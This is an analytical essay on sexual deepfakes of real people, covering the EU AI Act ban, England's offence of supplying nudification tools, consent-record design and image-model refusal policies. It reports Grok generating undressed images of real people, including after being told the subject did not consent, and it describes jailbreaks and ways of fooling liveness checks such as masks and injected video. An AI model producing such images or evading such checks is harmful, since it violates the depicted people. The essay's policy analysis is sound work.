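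Adrienne de Ruiter argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021) that people have an interest in how others represent them digitally, and that a deepfake can wrong them by using their face or voice in a way they would object to. On this view, the colleague in request B has a complaint even if nobody but the requester ever sees the picture. A defender of Öhman's puzzle could reply that an amateur's charcoal nude of her also represents her in a way she would hate, yet few people think the amateur should be imprisoned for it. The realism of a deepfake must therefore matter, but it is not obvious why it should if the requester is the only viewer and knows the picture is false.

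In *The "New Voyeurism"* (2025), Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak argue that the criminal law should cover creating and soliciting sexual deepfakes, and they compare the maker to a voyeur. A man who watches a neighbour undress through a hole in the wall commits a crime even if she never finds out, so the law already accepts that a person can suffer a sexual wrong without knowing it. An offence limited to sharing applies only after a deepfake has been made, but McGlynn and Toparlak stress that women already live with the threat that anyone with their photograph can make one.

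The main objection to comparing deepfakes with voyeurism is that a voyeur sees his neighbour's actual body, while a man looking at a deepfake of her sees only software's guess and learns nothing about her. Voyeurism law therefore protects a privacy interest that deepfakes do not invade in the same way, but this does not show that privacy is the only interest at stake. Many women would object to a man watching them through a hole in the wall even if frosted glass let him see only a blur, because he would still be using them for sexual gratification without their consent.

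A thought experiment can separate the wrong of creating a sexual deepfake from the risk that it will leak. A program shows a man one realistic nude of his colleague for a minute, on a screen that cannot be photographed, and then destroys it. Anyone who thinks she still has a complaint believes that creation is wrong in itself, while anyone who now sees nothing worse than a fantasy was worried about leaks. Real image services do carry that risk, because they produce a file that the man can copy, a thief can steal, and a hosted provider may keep on a server along with the prompt.

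Making a deepfake with a model also differs from fantasizing because it requires somebody else's product. A man can imagine his colleague naked without help, and stopping him would mean policing his thoughts. But even if he is morally free to have a picture of the same thing, it does not follow that a company must supply it, just as an illustrator may turn down the commission without invading his private life. A developer can therefore have its model refuse without solving Öhman's dilemma.

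This reasoning is a stronger basis for a developer's decision than for a legal conclusion. American courts may also protect some purely private material. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel agreed with the judge who dismissed the possession charge in *Anderegg*, though only for AI-generated images that depict no real child.

### When nobody knows where the picture will go

A model often has no reliable information about which country the requester is in, because he can disguise his location. Even if his location is clear, he can make the picture in Ohio, send it to a friend in Seoul and post it on a website in the Netherlands, while the colleague lives in Leeds. The relevant law may depend on where he later decides to share the picture.

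One response would be to apply the most lenient law that might be relevant, and treat private creation as lawful until there is evidence of a plan to share. The arithmetic counts against this. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 75% chance that the colleague did not consent, a 20% chance that the requester is somewhere that punishes creation, and, everywhere else, a 10% chance that he will later share the picture illegally. If these chances are independent, and requesters with reasonable but mistaken beliefs are few enough to ignore, the chance that the picture will be part of a crime is:

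0.75 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 21%

If the model knew that he was in a place that punishes only sharing, the figure would fall to 0.75 × 0.10, or 7.5%. Most of the risk in the first calculation therefore comes from not knowing where he is. It would be absurd to make a picture of a sunset that had a one-in-five chance of being criminal, and it is hard to see why a nude of someone's colleague should be treated more favourably.

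When the model does not know which country's law applies, it makes more sense to look at what the laws on sexual deepfakes have in common than to obey the strictest law in the world. Some countries ban all pornography, so a model following the strictest law could not make a nude of an invented adult for anyone. The English, American, European and Korean offences all depend in some way on the depicted person's not having agreed, and they differ mainly in how early they apply. The model should use the earliest point and ask for good evidence of consent before it creates a realistic intimate image of a real person. With that evidence, it can make the picture for private use, but it needs separate evidence of consent to publication before it posts the picture or helps a user who says he will.

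The drawback of refusing is that, where private creation is lawful, the model turns away a man who would keep the picture to himself and break no law. It does so because he might be somewhere else or might change his mind. The model cannot verify his promise to keep the picture private, just as it cannot verify his claim that the woman in it agreed. If the provider has reliably established that he is in a place that punishes only sharing, uncertainty about the law no longer justifies the refusal. The remaining grounds are the smaller risk that he will share the picture and whatever wrong there is in making it at all. A developer that refuses on the second ground should admit that it is going beyond the law.

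## Provider duties and records of consent

A regulator can test how an image service handles requests like request B without knowing whether the colleague in it agreed. It can send the service a few hundred such requests and count the images it returns. Two laws that took effect in 2026, one in the EU and one in England and Wales, treat the tool and its supplier separately from the person who typed the request.

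### The European test for providers and deployers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) put the ban on non-consensual intimate material into Article 5(1) of the AI Act as point (ba). Read alone, point (ba) would cover almost any capable image generator, because almost any of them can produce such material for somebody. Paragraph 1a narrows it. A provider breaks the ban if making the material is the system's intended purpose, as with an app that advertises undressing women. A provider of any other system breaks it only if all of the following are true:

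- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome of how the system is built or what it lets users do.
- Users can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A single anomalous picture that nobody can reproduce is therefore not a breach, and neither is a picture from a model that a skilled hobbyist has substantially rebuilt. Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Because the state of the art changes, a filter that was adequate in 2026 may not be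 adequate in 2028.

Usage restrictions are only one of several measures on the list. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note on the ban, concludes that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. A tick-box where users promise they have consent is little more than a contract term, so it would probably fail for the same reason.

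Deployers, the businesses and other organisations that use a system professionally, have a separate test. They break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of generating or manipulating the prohibited material. A deployer that generates a nude by accident therefore does not break the ban, even if the system had no safeguards. An advertising agency that bypasses a model's strong safeguards to make a nude of an actress has broken the ban, although the model's provider may not have.

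The outcome is less clear when a deployer is wrong about consent. Suppose a studio makes a nude image of a performer after her agent sends it a forged consent form. The prohibited material is by definition non-consensual, so the studio can argue that it never had the purpose of making any. A regulator could answer that the purpose of making the intimate picture is enough, and that the studio bears the risk of a forgery. The wording fits the studio's argument slightly better.

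### The English offence of supplying a generator

Section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, added by section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has been in force since 29 June 2026. It applies to anyone who builds, modifies, provides or offers to provide a "thing" for producing purported intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence can cover a website, a downloadable model or a file that adapts an existing model to generate nudes.

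Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) describes the offence as supplying AI tools "with the purpose" of creating fake nudes, but the prosecution does not have to prove what the supplier wanted. It is enough that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier had made or supplied the tool for that use. Advertising, default settings and the supplier's knowledge of its customers could all be relevant.

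The definition of a generator does not mention consent either. An app built for couples who want nude pictures of each other is a generator, so its supplier has to rely on a defence and prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. The government defended putting the burden of proof on the supplier in a human rights memorandum, the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). It argued that the accused knows which steps it took and can show them, whereas prosecutors would struggle to prove that it took too few.

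In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), ministers presented the measure as a ban on nudification tools. The provider of a general-purpose assistant that refuses to undress people is unlikely to need the defence, because no reasonable person would think it supplied the assistant for that use. The operator of an image editor is at much greater legal risk if the editor undresses anyone on request and the operator can see that many customers use it for nothing else.

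The maximum sentence is three years in prison, six times the maximum for making the picture. Managers who consent to the offence or connive at it are guilty along with the company. A hosting service that unknowingly stores a generator for a user is protected if it removes the file promptly on finding out. The police, the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have their own defences, but a company testing its safeguards does not, so it has to show that it took all reasonable steps.

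| | EU ban, as it applies to providers | Section 66I |
|---|---|---|
| Building a tool without releasing or using it | Not covered | Covered |
| A tool meant for nudes of consenting people | Probably lawful if it collects consent reliably | An offence, unless the supplier proves it took all reasonable steps |
| A tool that can depict only invented people | Not covered | Not covered |
| Who has to prove the state of the safeguards | The authority, though the provider should be able to demonstrate them | The accused |
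| Maximum penalty | €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover | Three years in prison, a fine, or both |

### Complying without knowing whether she agreed

Suppose the man in request B finds a new way around a provider's filters and generates the nude image of his colleague. The provider has complied with the EU ban, whether or not she consented, if its safeguards were reasonable and adequate and it closes the gap when it learns of it. A provider that releases the same model without safeguards is in breach on release, even if every woman in the first thousand images it generates had consented.

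This makes the provider's task manageable, because it can measure how often its system fails even though it cannot measure consent. A tester might upload photographs of adults who have agreed to take part, claim in each prompt that the person consented, and record how often the system produces a nude. If none of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%:

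3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

On a large service with a million real attempts, a failure rate just under 0.3% would still allow almost 3,000 pictures. The estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble what users try, but determined users invent tricks that testers did not think of. Neither law sets a numerical limit on failures. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital allows safeguards that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A court would probably follow the recital, since no filter stops everything.

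This helps the colleague less than it helps the provider. If her picture is one of the 3,000, the provider may have done all that the law requires, and her remaining options are criminal law against the man and a request to have the picture removed. Both laws require the provider to build a system that rarely makes such pictures, with refusal as one of several tools, but neither gives the model a way to determine whether a particular requester is honest.

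### Enforcement so far

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the ban. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), the AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. Grok on X appears to meet both descriptions. A small nudification website running someone else's model would fall to a national authority, which may have trouble identifying the site's owner.

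On 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, the Commission also questioned Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. It asked what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading through their services and to keep users, including children, from downloading illegal ones (The Brussels Times). Starting with the app stores is sensible because they are few and easy to find. According to iKNOW Politics' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, investigations into X under the Digital Services Act and the GDPR had opened almost immediately after the Grok images spread, so the EU had some power to act before the ban.

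People can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. The ban is too new for any decision to show what "adequate" means in practice, and the Commission's guidelines on it are still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* explains that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, so even final guidelines would not settle the meaning.

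### Objections from digital rights groups

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation that studies automated systems, supported the ban while it was still in draft, with conditions that Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) set out in *Addition to the AI Act*. They wanted to limit liability to systems without adequate safeguards, since nobody can guarantee that users will never get round a system's safeguards. They argued that anyone who strips the protections from an open-source model should be liable, not the original developer. They also wanted apps to obtain consent for any picture of a real person, except in art and satire.

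The final text meets the condition about safeguards and partly protects open-source developers, because it takes account of how a system is released. It does not define how much retraining counts as a "significant" modification, which could determine how the rules treat a model that anyone can retrain in an afternoon. It also has no exception for satire, so the ban covers the photorealistic nude in request D, however serious its political point.

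In June, AlgorithmWatch and eight other organisations signed a much more hostile paper, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. EDRi opposed the whole package of amendments, mainly because it delayed and weakened other safeguards in the AI Act. The ban was a small part of the package. The signatories accepted that sexual deepfakes cause severe harm, but objected that legislators had rushed the ban through in a package meant for technical simplification, although the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions.

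EDRi's most persuasive objection to the ban itself is that it encourages providers to filter too much, because they can be fined millions of euros for blocking too little but face no penalty under the ban for blocking too much. Sex workers, sexual health educators and consenting couples may therefore lose access to tools they can legally use. Legislators replied in recital 14 that the ban is closely tailored, since it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, excludes consensual material and requires only reasonable measures. That is a good defence of the text, but providers still have the same incentive to filter too much.

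The paper also warned against holding a provider liable merely because someone could jailbreak its system, or trick it into ignoring its restrictions. The final wording largely avoids this, although a provider must still prepare for foreseeable jailbreaks and fix those that people report. EDRi's complaint that the ban focuses on identifiability instead of consent is weaker. Only a real person can consent, and without the identifiability requirement the ban would also cover nudes of people who do not exist, which AlgorithmWatch had asked legislators to exclude.

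Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the amendments, defended the ban in TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. He said victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding an image, whereas the ban stops it "at source". This is the best reason for regulating tools at all, but it does not address the complaint about procedure, since Parliament could have reached the same result through the ordinary review, though probably later.

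### What a consent record needs

A provider that wants to offer intimate images of real people has to do more than filter. According to recital 12, a system intended for material under the prohibition should have a means of distribution that enables "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person". This makes sense if it refers to tools intended for intimate images of real people, which are lawful when those people agree, since consent records could not make a system intended for non-consensual images lawful. The reference to distribution suggests that such tools belong in a hosted service with accounts, because a provider has no way to collect consent once the model is running on someone else's computer.

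The regulation does not describe the record itself. A sound record would first establish that the person giving consent is physically present and is the person in the picture. The requester can supply the contact details of the person pictured, but he might give the number of his own second phone, so whoever answers should have to pass a live check. The software prompts them for unpredictable actions, such as turning their head and reading out a few digits, which a printed photograph or an old clip cannot do. It then compares their face with the uploaded picture only, which avoids the false matches of a gallery search. The provider also needs evidence that the person is an adult now and was one when the source photograph was taken.

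A live check can fail if someone holds a mask or screen up to the camera, or bypasses the camera and feeds generated video straight into the software. A real-time deepfake can also show the head turning on request. The provider therefore has to check the device and the video feed as well as the face.

The record also needs to state what the woman agreed to. She should see the source photograph, a plain description of the nudity or sexual act, the name on the requester's account, and who will be able to see the result. The provider should ask her about creation and sharing separately. "I agree to AI processing of my image" would not be enough, since she might think it meant only a minor edit, such as improving the background.

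The provider must then tie the record to the particular generation. Software can compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the file changes, for the source photograph and for the description she approved. The provider issues a permission that works once and only with those two hashes. If the man swaps in another photograph or rewrites the prompt, the permission fails and he has to ask again.

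The person depicted cannot approve the finished picture before the system makes it, because the system needs her consent to make it. She can approve the description first, then see the picture before the requester does. If it shows something she did not expect, she can delete it so that the requester never receives it.

Consent should expire, and the person depicted should be able to withdraw it. If permission lapses after a day, the user cannot rely on it months later. Withdrawal before generation cancels the permission. Withdrawal afterwards can stop further edits and delete the provider's copies, but it cannot recall a file the user has already downloaded. The provider should explain this limit on the consent screen, before the person agrees.

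### Likeness enrolment, voice consent and performer records

No widely used system does all of this, but several do parts of it. OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in September 2025, let people enrol their own likeness through a feature called "cameo". The user recorded a short video, moving her head and speaking numbers aloud, and then chose whether only she, people she approved, her mutual contacts or everyone could put her in videos. She could see the videos others made with her likeness, including unpublished drafts, and could delete them or withdraw access. OpenAI renamed the feature "characters" after a trademark dispute with the company Cameo, and in March 2026 announced it was closing Sora. The design is still worth studying, although OpenAI did not permit sexual content.

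At first, Sora let users choose who could use their likeness but not what it could be used for. A Business Insider journalist who had opened her likeness to everyone found that strangers had used it in fetish videos. OpenAI later let users add written restrictions, but users can only forbid the subjects they think of. Having them approve each video description separately would have avoided this problem but made the app far less fun.

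Voice-cloning companies have faced the same problem for longer. Microsoft requires customers who want a custom synthetic voice to supply a recording in which the speaker acknowledges that a named company will use the voice, and software compares that recording with the voice in the training data. This establishes much more than a tick-box does, but the statement usually covers the cloned voice as a whole, not each sentence it will later speak. Many services ask for less. Four of the six voice-cloning products that Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined in 2025 accepted the customer's own assurance of having the right to clone the voice.

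The oldest of these systems is an American one for film. Under 18 U.S.C. 2257, anyone who produces sexually explicit pictures of real people must examine each performer's identity document, record their legal name, date of birth and other names, index the record to each work, and label every copy with the records' location. The law covers digitally manipulated images of an actual human being, but how it applies to a scene nobody performed is uncertain. A companion section covers simulated sex.

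These records tie a person to a particular work better than most AI systems do, but they document age, not consent. Congress passed the law in 1988, after the discovery that Traci Lords had appeared in many pornographic films while under 18. She had used false identity documents, so a producer who copied them would have had a complete file with the wrong age. Card companies have since partly addressed the lack of consent records. Mastercard, for example, has required banks that serve adult websites to ensure that the sites keep documented consent from the people shown.

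| System | Live match to the person | Stated scope | Link to each work | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora likeness enrolment | Yes, by video and voice | Mainly who may use it | Yes, she could see each video | Yes |
| Voice cloning with a spoken statement | Compares voices, but the speaker may not be live | The voice as a whole | Usually not | Depends on the contract |
| Voice cloning with a tick-box | No | Whatever the customer claims | No | Only by complaint |
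| Section 2257 records | A document check | None, because the records concern age | Yes | None |

### Impersonation, pressure and stored faces

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported that it got past Sora's live check within a day of the launch by using public footage of well-known people. The company had a commercial reason to publicise this, but the attack is plausible, and a jealous former boyfriend may have more footage of a woman than the public has of an executive.

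Better software can reduce impersonation, but it does little about pressure. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people complete a consent check. Of these, 900 are the women in the pictures, 45 of whom have agreed only because they are afraid of a partner, and 100 are impostors. The check passes 98% of the real women, frightened or not, and 5% of the impostors:

900 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.05 = 882 + 5 = 887 consent records

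About 49 of those records are worthless, five from impostors and 44 from frightened women. If the provider buys software that passes only 1% of impostors, the number falls to 45. After a decent identity check, nearly all the remaining worthless records come from frightened women who gave their real identities.

The case of GirlsDoPorn, an American website, shows that complete paperwork can hide deception. Its producers had the performers sign contracts, but in January 2020 a San Diego judge awarded 22 women almost $13 million after finding that the producers had deceived them, in particular by promising that the videos would not appear online. An inspector who looked only at the files would have seen that the women were adults and had signed.

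A provider can make it a little harder for a requester to pressure a woman into consenting. It can contact her separately and give her several hours to answer. It can also send the requester the same message whether she refuses, ignores the request or fails the face check, so he does not learn that she said no. These steps do not help if he is sitting beside her. A provider could reasonably decline to handle some requests, for instance when the same man keeps asking after earlier refusals.

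Consent records also create a new danger, because they link a woman's face, and perhaps her identity document, to the existence of a nude image of her. In July 2025 hackers obtained about 13,000 selfies and identity photographs that women had submitted for verification to Tea, an American app for sharing warnings about men. Tea had promised in its privacy policy to delete the selfies after verification. A leak from an intimate-image service would be worse, since it could also expose the intimate images.

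The GDPR requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. Deleting the video of the live check and keeping only a signed note that it succeeded would leave less to steal, but it would also make consent harder to prove. If a woman later insists that she never took part, the note shows only that the software accepted somebody, whereas the video would help to resolve the dispute. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the video, store it apart from the image and delete it after a fixed period that she knows about in advance. The provider could keep the hashes and the approved description for longer, because they reveal much less.

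### Request A under this procedure

In request A, the user wants a nude version of a photograph that she says shows herself. A provider with a consent procedure would ask her to complete a live check and would compare her face with the one in the photograph. If the faces match and the evidence shows that she is an adult and was one when the photograph was taken, the provider can treat her as the depicted person. Section 66E then does not apply, but the EU ban still requires her explicit consent, which she can give by approving the description.

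The system would record a single permission, limited to a nude based on that photograph and to her account, and show her the result. If she asks for a more explicit version the next day, she has to approve the new description, though a fresh live check might take only a few seconds. If she wants to post the picture, the provider should ask for her consent to that separately.

If the photograph shows her flatmate, the comparison should fail and end the request. The user might try to get round this by asking the flatmate to "test a face filter" on her phone. The consent screen should prevent this if it states in large type that the camera is being used to approve a nude picture, and if the flatmate reads it. An identical twin would pass the comparison, and a sister who looks very similar might too. A boyfriend standing behind the phone could make the user ask for a picture she does not want,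 and every item in the record would still be accurate.

Some honest users will fail a face match because their photograph is 15 years old or badly lit, or because they have had facial surgery. A user who fails can upload a more recent picture, but she may decide that a nude image of herself is not worth a face scan. The model should then decline to make a realistic image without suggesting that she lied, and it could offer a drawing that nobody would mistake for a photograph.

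## Refusing every sexualised image of a real person

Few image services have a consent procedure like the one described for request A, so most must either rely on what the requester says or refuse. The simplest policy is to refuse to make any realistic sexualised image of a real person, whoever asks and whatever they say about consent. The model must still judge whether the subject is real and whether the image would be sexualised, but not whether the requester is telling the truth.

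### Why some rules forbid more than the wrong itself

Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that they differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court does it for a standard afterwards, with evidence about the case. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply, which makes it better suited to frequent conduct. Requests for sexual pictures are common, and a model applying a standard to them would lack the evidence that a court would hear.

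Rules get some cases wrong because, as Frederick Schauer argues in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), they are generalisations that fit their purposes imperfectly. A restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbances will turn away a dog that would have slept under the table, and will admit a screaming child. If the waiter lets in every dog he thinks is quiet, he is judging each case and no longer applying the ban.

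A prophylactic rule forbids a wrong along with similar conduct that may be innocent, because nobody can reliably tell them apart in each case. *Keech v Sandford* (1726) is an early English example. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child, and when the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him give it up, although nobody had shown that he cheated. If honest trustees could keep such leases, dishonest ones would have little reason to try hard to renew them for the child, and courts could seldom tell the two apart.

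The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966). Police must warn suspects in custody of their rights before questioning them. Without the warning, prosecutors generally cannot use a confession to prove guilt, even if the suspect confessed willingly. David Strauss argued in *The Ubiquity of Prophylactic Rules* (1988) that constitutional law is full of such rules, because courts have to allow for their own mistakes in judging individual cases. A model is in a worse position than a court because it cannot question witnesses.

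### Testing the four premises

The argument for categorical refusal has four premises: the model cannot observe the facts that make an image wrongful, its mistakes harm someone outside the conversation and are hard to undo, requesters will tailor their requests to fit any exception, and little is lost by refusing.

The first premise is true of an ordinary chat, where the model has only the requester's word about consent. It stops being true if the provider collects good evidence of consent from the depicted person, so it supports refusing only while that evidence is missing.

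The second premise is also largely right. The colleague in request B cannot object before the model makes the picture, and once the man has downloaded it, the provider cannot get it back. A wrongful refusal also harms someone, but that person is in the conversation and can complain or look elsewhere. The model cannot predict which pictures will leak, so it has to act on the average harm. Anyone who believes that a private deepfake does no harm until it leaks will estimate that average as lower.

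The third premise needs a qualification. If a model makes sexualised images of men's wives but not of their colleagues, some men will claim that a colleague is their wife. But requesters can also adapt to a categorical refusal, by asking for images just outside the refused category or by using another tool. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 163 nudification sites that appeared to be accessible from Britain, so a refusal will not always prevent the image from being made.

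The fourth premise is the weakest. A husband who wanted an anniversary picture loses little from a refusal, but a performer who sells synthetic pictures of herself may lose income, and a woman considering breast reconstruction may lose a useful preview. How much people lose also depends on what counts as sexualised, because a rule that covers swimwear affects far more people than one that covers only nudity.

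### The threshold for refusing

How likely must non-consent be before the model should refuse? Let *p* be the probability that the depicted person does not consent, *H* the harm of a non-consensual image and *B* the benefit of a consensual one. Making the image has an expected harm of *pH* and an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*B*. The model should refuse when the harm is greater:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

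If a non-consensual image does 50 times as much harm as a consensual one does good, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. At ten times as much, it is about 9%, and if the harm and benefit are equal, it is 50%.

The ratio of 50 is a judgement that one woman's humiliation outweighs the pleasure several dozen couples get from their pictures. Nobody has measured it. Some people think no amount of pleasure for others can justify making a sexual image of a woman against her will. They would reject the calculation and set the threshold at or near zero.

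Suppose that 10,000 people ask for a nude of somebody else, and that 20% of them have that person's consent. As in the earlier example about requesters' claims, 95% of those with consent mention it, and 70% of those without it claim to have it. If the model accepts every claim, it makes:

2,000 × 0.95 = 1,900 consensual images

8,000 × 0.70 = 5,600 non-consensual images

About 75% of the images are non-consensual, far above the 2% threshold. With *H* at 50 times *B*, the harm equals the benefit of 280,000 consensual images, but only 1,900 consensual images are gained.

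The table shows how far one assumption would have to move, with the others unchanged, before accepting claims did as much good as harm.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a multiple of benefit | 50 | 0.34 |
| People without consent who claim it | 70% | 0.475%, or 38 people in 8,000 |
| Requests with consent | 20% | 97.4% |

Changing a single assumption reverses the result only if the change is enormous, but smaller changes to several assumptions can reverse it together. If 90% of requests are consensual and the harm is only ten times the benefit, accepting claims produces 8,550 consensual images and 700 non-consensual ones, and the benefit exceeds the harm by 8,550 to 7,000. A service whose users mostly wanted pictures of themselves might have figures like these. But it would need evidence for them, and its mix of users would change once people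 learned that it accepted claims.

The calculation also assumes that a refusal prevents the picture. Suppose instead that 80% of the people without consent get it from another tool, compared with 20% of the people who have consent, because the first group is more determined. Refusing then prevents only a fifth of the harm and still costs four-fifths of the benefit:

50 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5

The effective ratio falls from 50 to 12.5, which raises the threshold to about 7%. That is still about a tenth of the 75% chance that a claim of consent is false, so the picture is still not worth producing, even though displacement makes refusal less useful to the colleague in request B.

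### Where "sexualised" begins

A rule that banned only what the law defines as an intimate image would allow some of the pictures that Reuters obtained from Grok. These showed reporters in small bikinis, and Grok produced them after the reporters had said that the subject did not consent. X went further in January 2026. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes X's announcement that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

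Judging an edit by what it changes works better than a literal ban on sexualised images of real people, which would stop a family from brightening a beach photograph. The model should refuse if the result would show an intimate state under English or EU law, or if the edit strips a person down to swimwear or adds a sexual pose, act or object. If the requester uploads no image, the model can compare the request with how the person would ordinarily dress in that setting, so a picture of an Olympic swimmer racing in her usual costume is acceptable.

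| Request about a real person | Treatment under the rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change the sky in a beach photograph | Make it | The edit exposes nothing new |
| Put a woman from an office portrait in a bikini | Refuse | The edit undresses her, even if no intimate-image law applies |
| Show her leaning on a desk in a suit | Make it | An ordinary pose |
| Show her clothed, in the position of a sex act | Refuse | A reasonable person would consider it sexual |
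| Restore a photograph of Botticelli's *Venus* | Make it | It shows a famous painting |
| Put a colleague's face on a photorealistic Venus | Refuse | It looks like a nude photograph of her |
| Draw a prime minister naked in an ink cartoon | Outside the rule | Nobody would mistake it for a photograph |
| Show a prime minister on the toilet, photorealistically | Refuse | Using a toilet is an intimate state in English law |

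A drawing can still be cruel. If a man asks for a cartoon of his colleague naked to pin up at work, the model should decline because he plans to harass her. That decision depends on context, so the model has to make it case by case.

Medical pictures and try-on tools need different treatment because they have ordinary uses. The European Union lists try-on applications, anatomical simulations and mammograms as examples of what its ban does not cover, provided they expose no intimate parts or have the depicted person's explicit consent. A general assistant can describe a patient's mammogram or explain a surgical scar without creating an intimate picture. A realistic preview of a reconstructed breast should come from a tool run by a clinic, because staff there know who the patient is and can record her consent.

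A clothes shop can also limit its try-on tool in ways a general assistant cannot, by offering only garments from its own catalogue, fixing the pose and requiring a live photograph of the customer. With those limits, a swimsuit try-on carries little risk. An assistant that accepts any uploaded photograph can safely show someone in a new coat, but it should show swimsuits and underwear on an invented model instead.

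A written sexual story about a real person can distress or defame them, but readers don't mistake it for a photograph, and section 66E does not cover it. A developer may still forbid such stories, but would need reasons other than those given here. If the requested text is an instruction for another image generator, or code that sends a photograph to one, the model should treat it as an image request because the result is the same.

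### Published company rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all ban non-consensual intimate material. According to 9to5Google, Google's policy also forbids sexually explicit activities, with possible exceptions. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which applies to Grok, uses different wording. Meta publishes separate rules for its models and its social networks, and the table uses its 2025 terms for the Llama 4 models.

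| Company | What the policy bans | Does the ban depend on consent? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-consensual intimate content; using a likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity | Yes |
| Anthropic | Non-consensual intimate imagery and tools designed to produce it | Yes |
| Anthropic | Sexually explicit content | No |
| Google | Content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery | Yes |
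| Google | Sexually explicit activities, with possible exceptions | No |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Impersonating someone without consent or legal right | Yes |
| SpaceXSI | Undressing real people, or altering their likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context | No exception stated |

SpaceXSI's wording is the closest to a categorical refusal. An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, prohibited only "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". The new clause is slightly less absolute than it looks, because it appears in a list of ways to violate a person's privacy or right to publicity. A woman who asks for a nude of herself could argue that she is violating nobody's privacy. By contrast, Grok's removal procedure, xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), covers images that show an identifiable person in an intimate or sexual context without their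 consent.

Anthropic's ban on explicit content gives sex acts, fetishes and erotic chats as examples, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a plain nude of a consenting adult. In a 2025 document on child safety, Anthropic said that its model Claude produced no images or video, so it could not make non-consensual intimate images. For a model that cannot produce images, the ban on making tools for such images matters more.

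A company whose policy depends on consent must still decide what its software should do when it cannot verify that consent. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says that automated systems and human reviewers look for attempts to use someone's image without consent. A reviewer who reads "she agreed" has no more evidence than the model had. The company has to accept the claim, refuse the request or collect better evidence, and the policy does not say which it has chosen. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every prompt in the Reuters test, but those prompts stated that the subject had not consented, so the refusals do not show how the systems would have treated a claim of consent.

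Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's moderation decisions. In a 2024 decision about explicit AI images of two female public figures, it recommended that Meta treat AI generation or manipulation as itself a sign that the person shown had not consented. A rule worded around consent would then work much like a categorical one.

### How well the rules hold

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives the most detailed published figures. It says that one model checks the request before generation, and another checks any uploaded images and the finished picture. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, the system showed a forbidden image in 0.52% of cases with Sunburst, one version of Images 2.5, and in 1.04% with Flare, the other version, compared with 2.07% for the previous model, Images 2.0.

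These percentages are consistent with a test of 193 prompts in which the three systems showed one, two and four forbidden images. With so few prompts, a system with a true failure rate of 1.5% would do as well as Sunburst about one time in five. OpenAI reports that the differences in the number of forbidden images shown were not statistically significant, and warns that its automated labels may contain errors. The sexual category is also not limited to real people. OpenAI grouped compromising depictions of real people with religious satire and other cases. In that mixed category, the failure rates for Images 2.5 were about 1.6% and 1.5%.

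Grok shows how poorly a stated restriction can work. At the peak in early January 2026, people used it thousands of times an hour to digitally undress others in its public replies, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment Grok* (2026) found that people had been using Grok's account to make sexual deepfakes since summer 2025, and that some of these showed children and teenagers.

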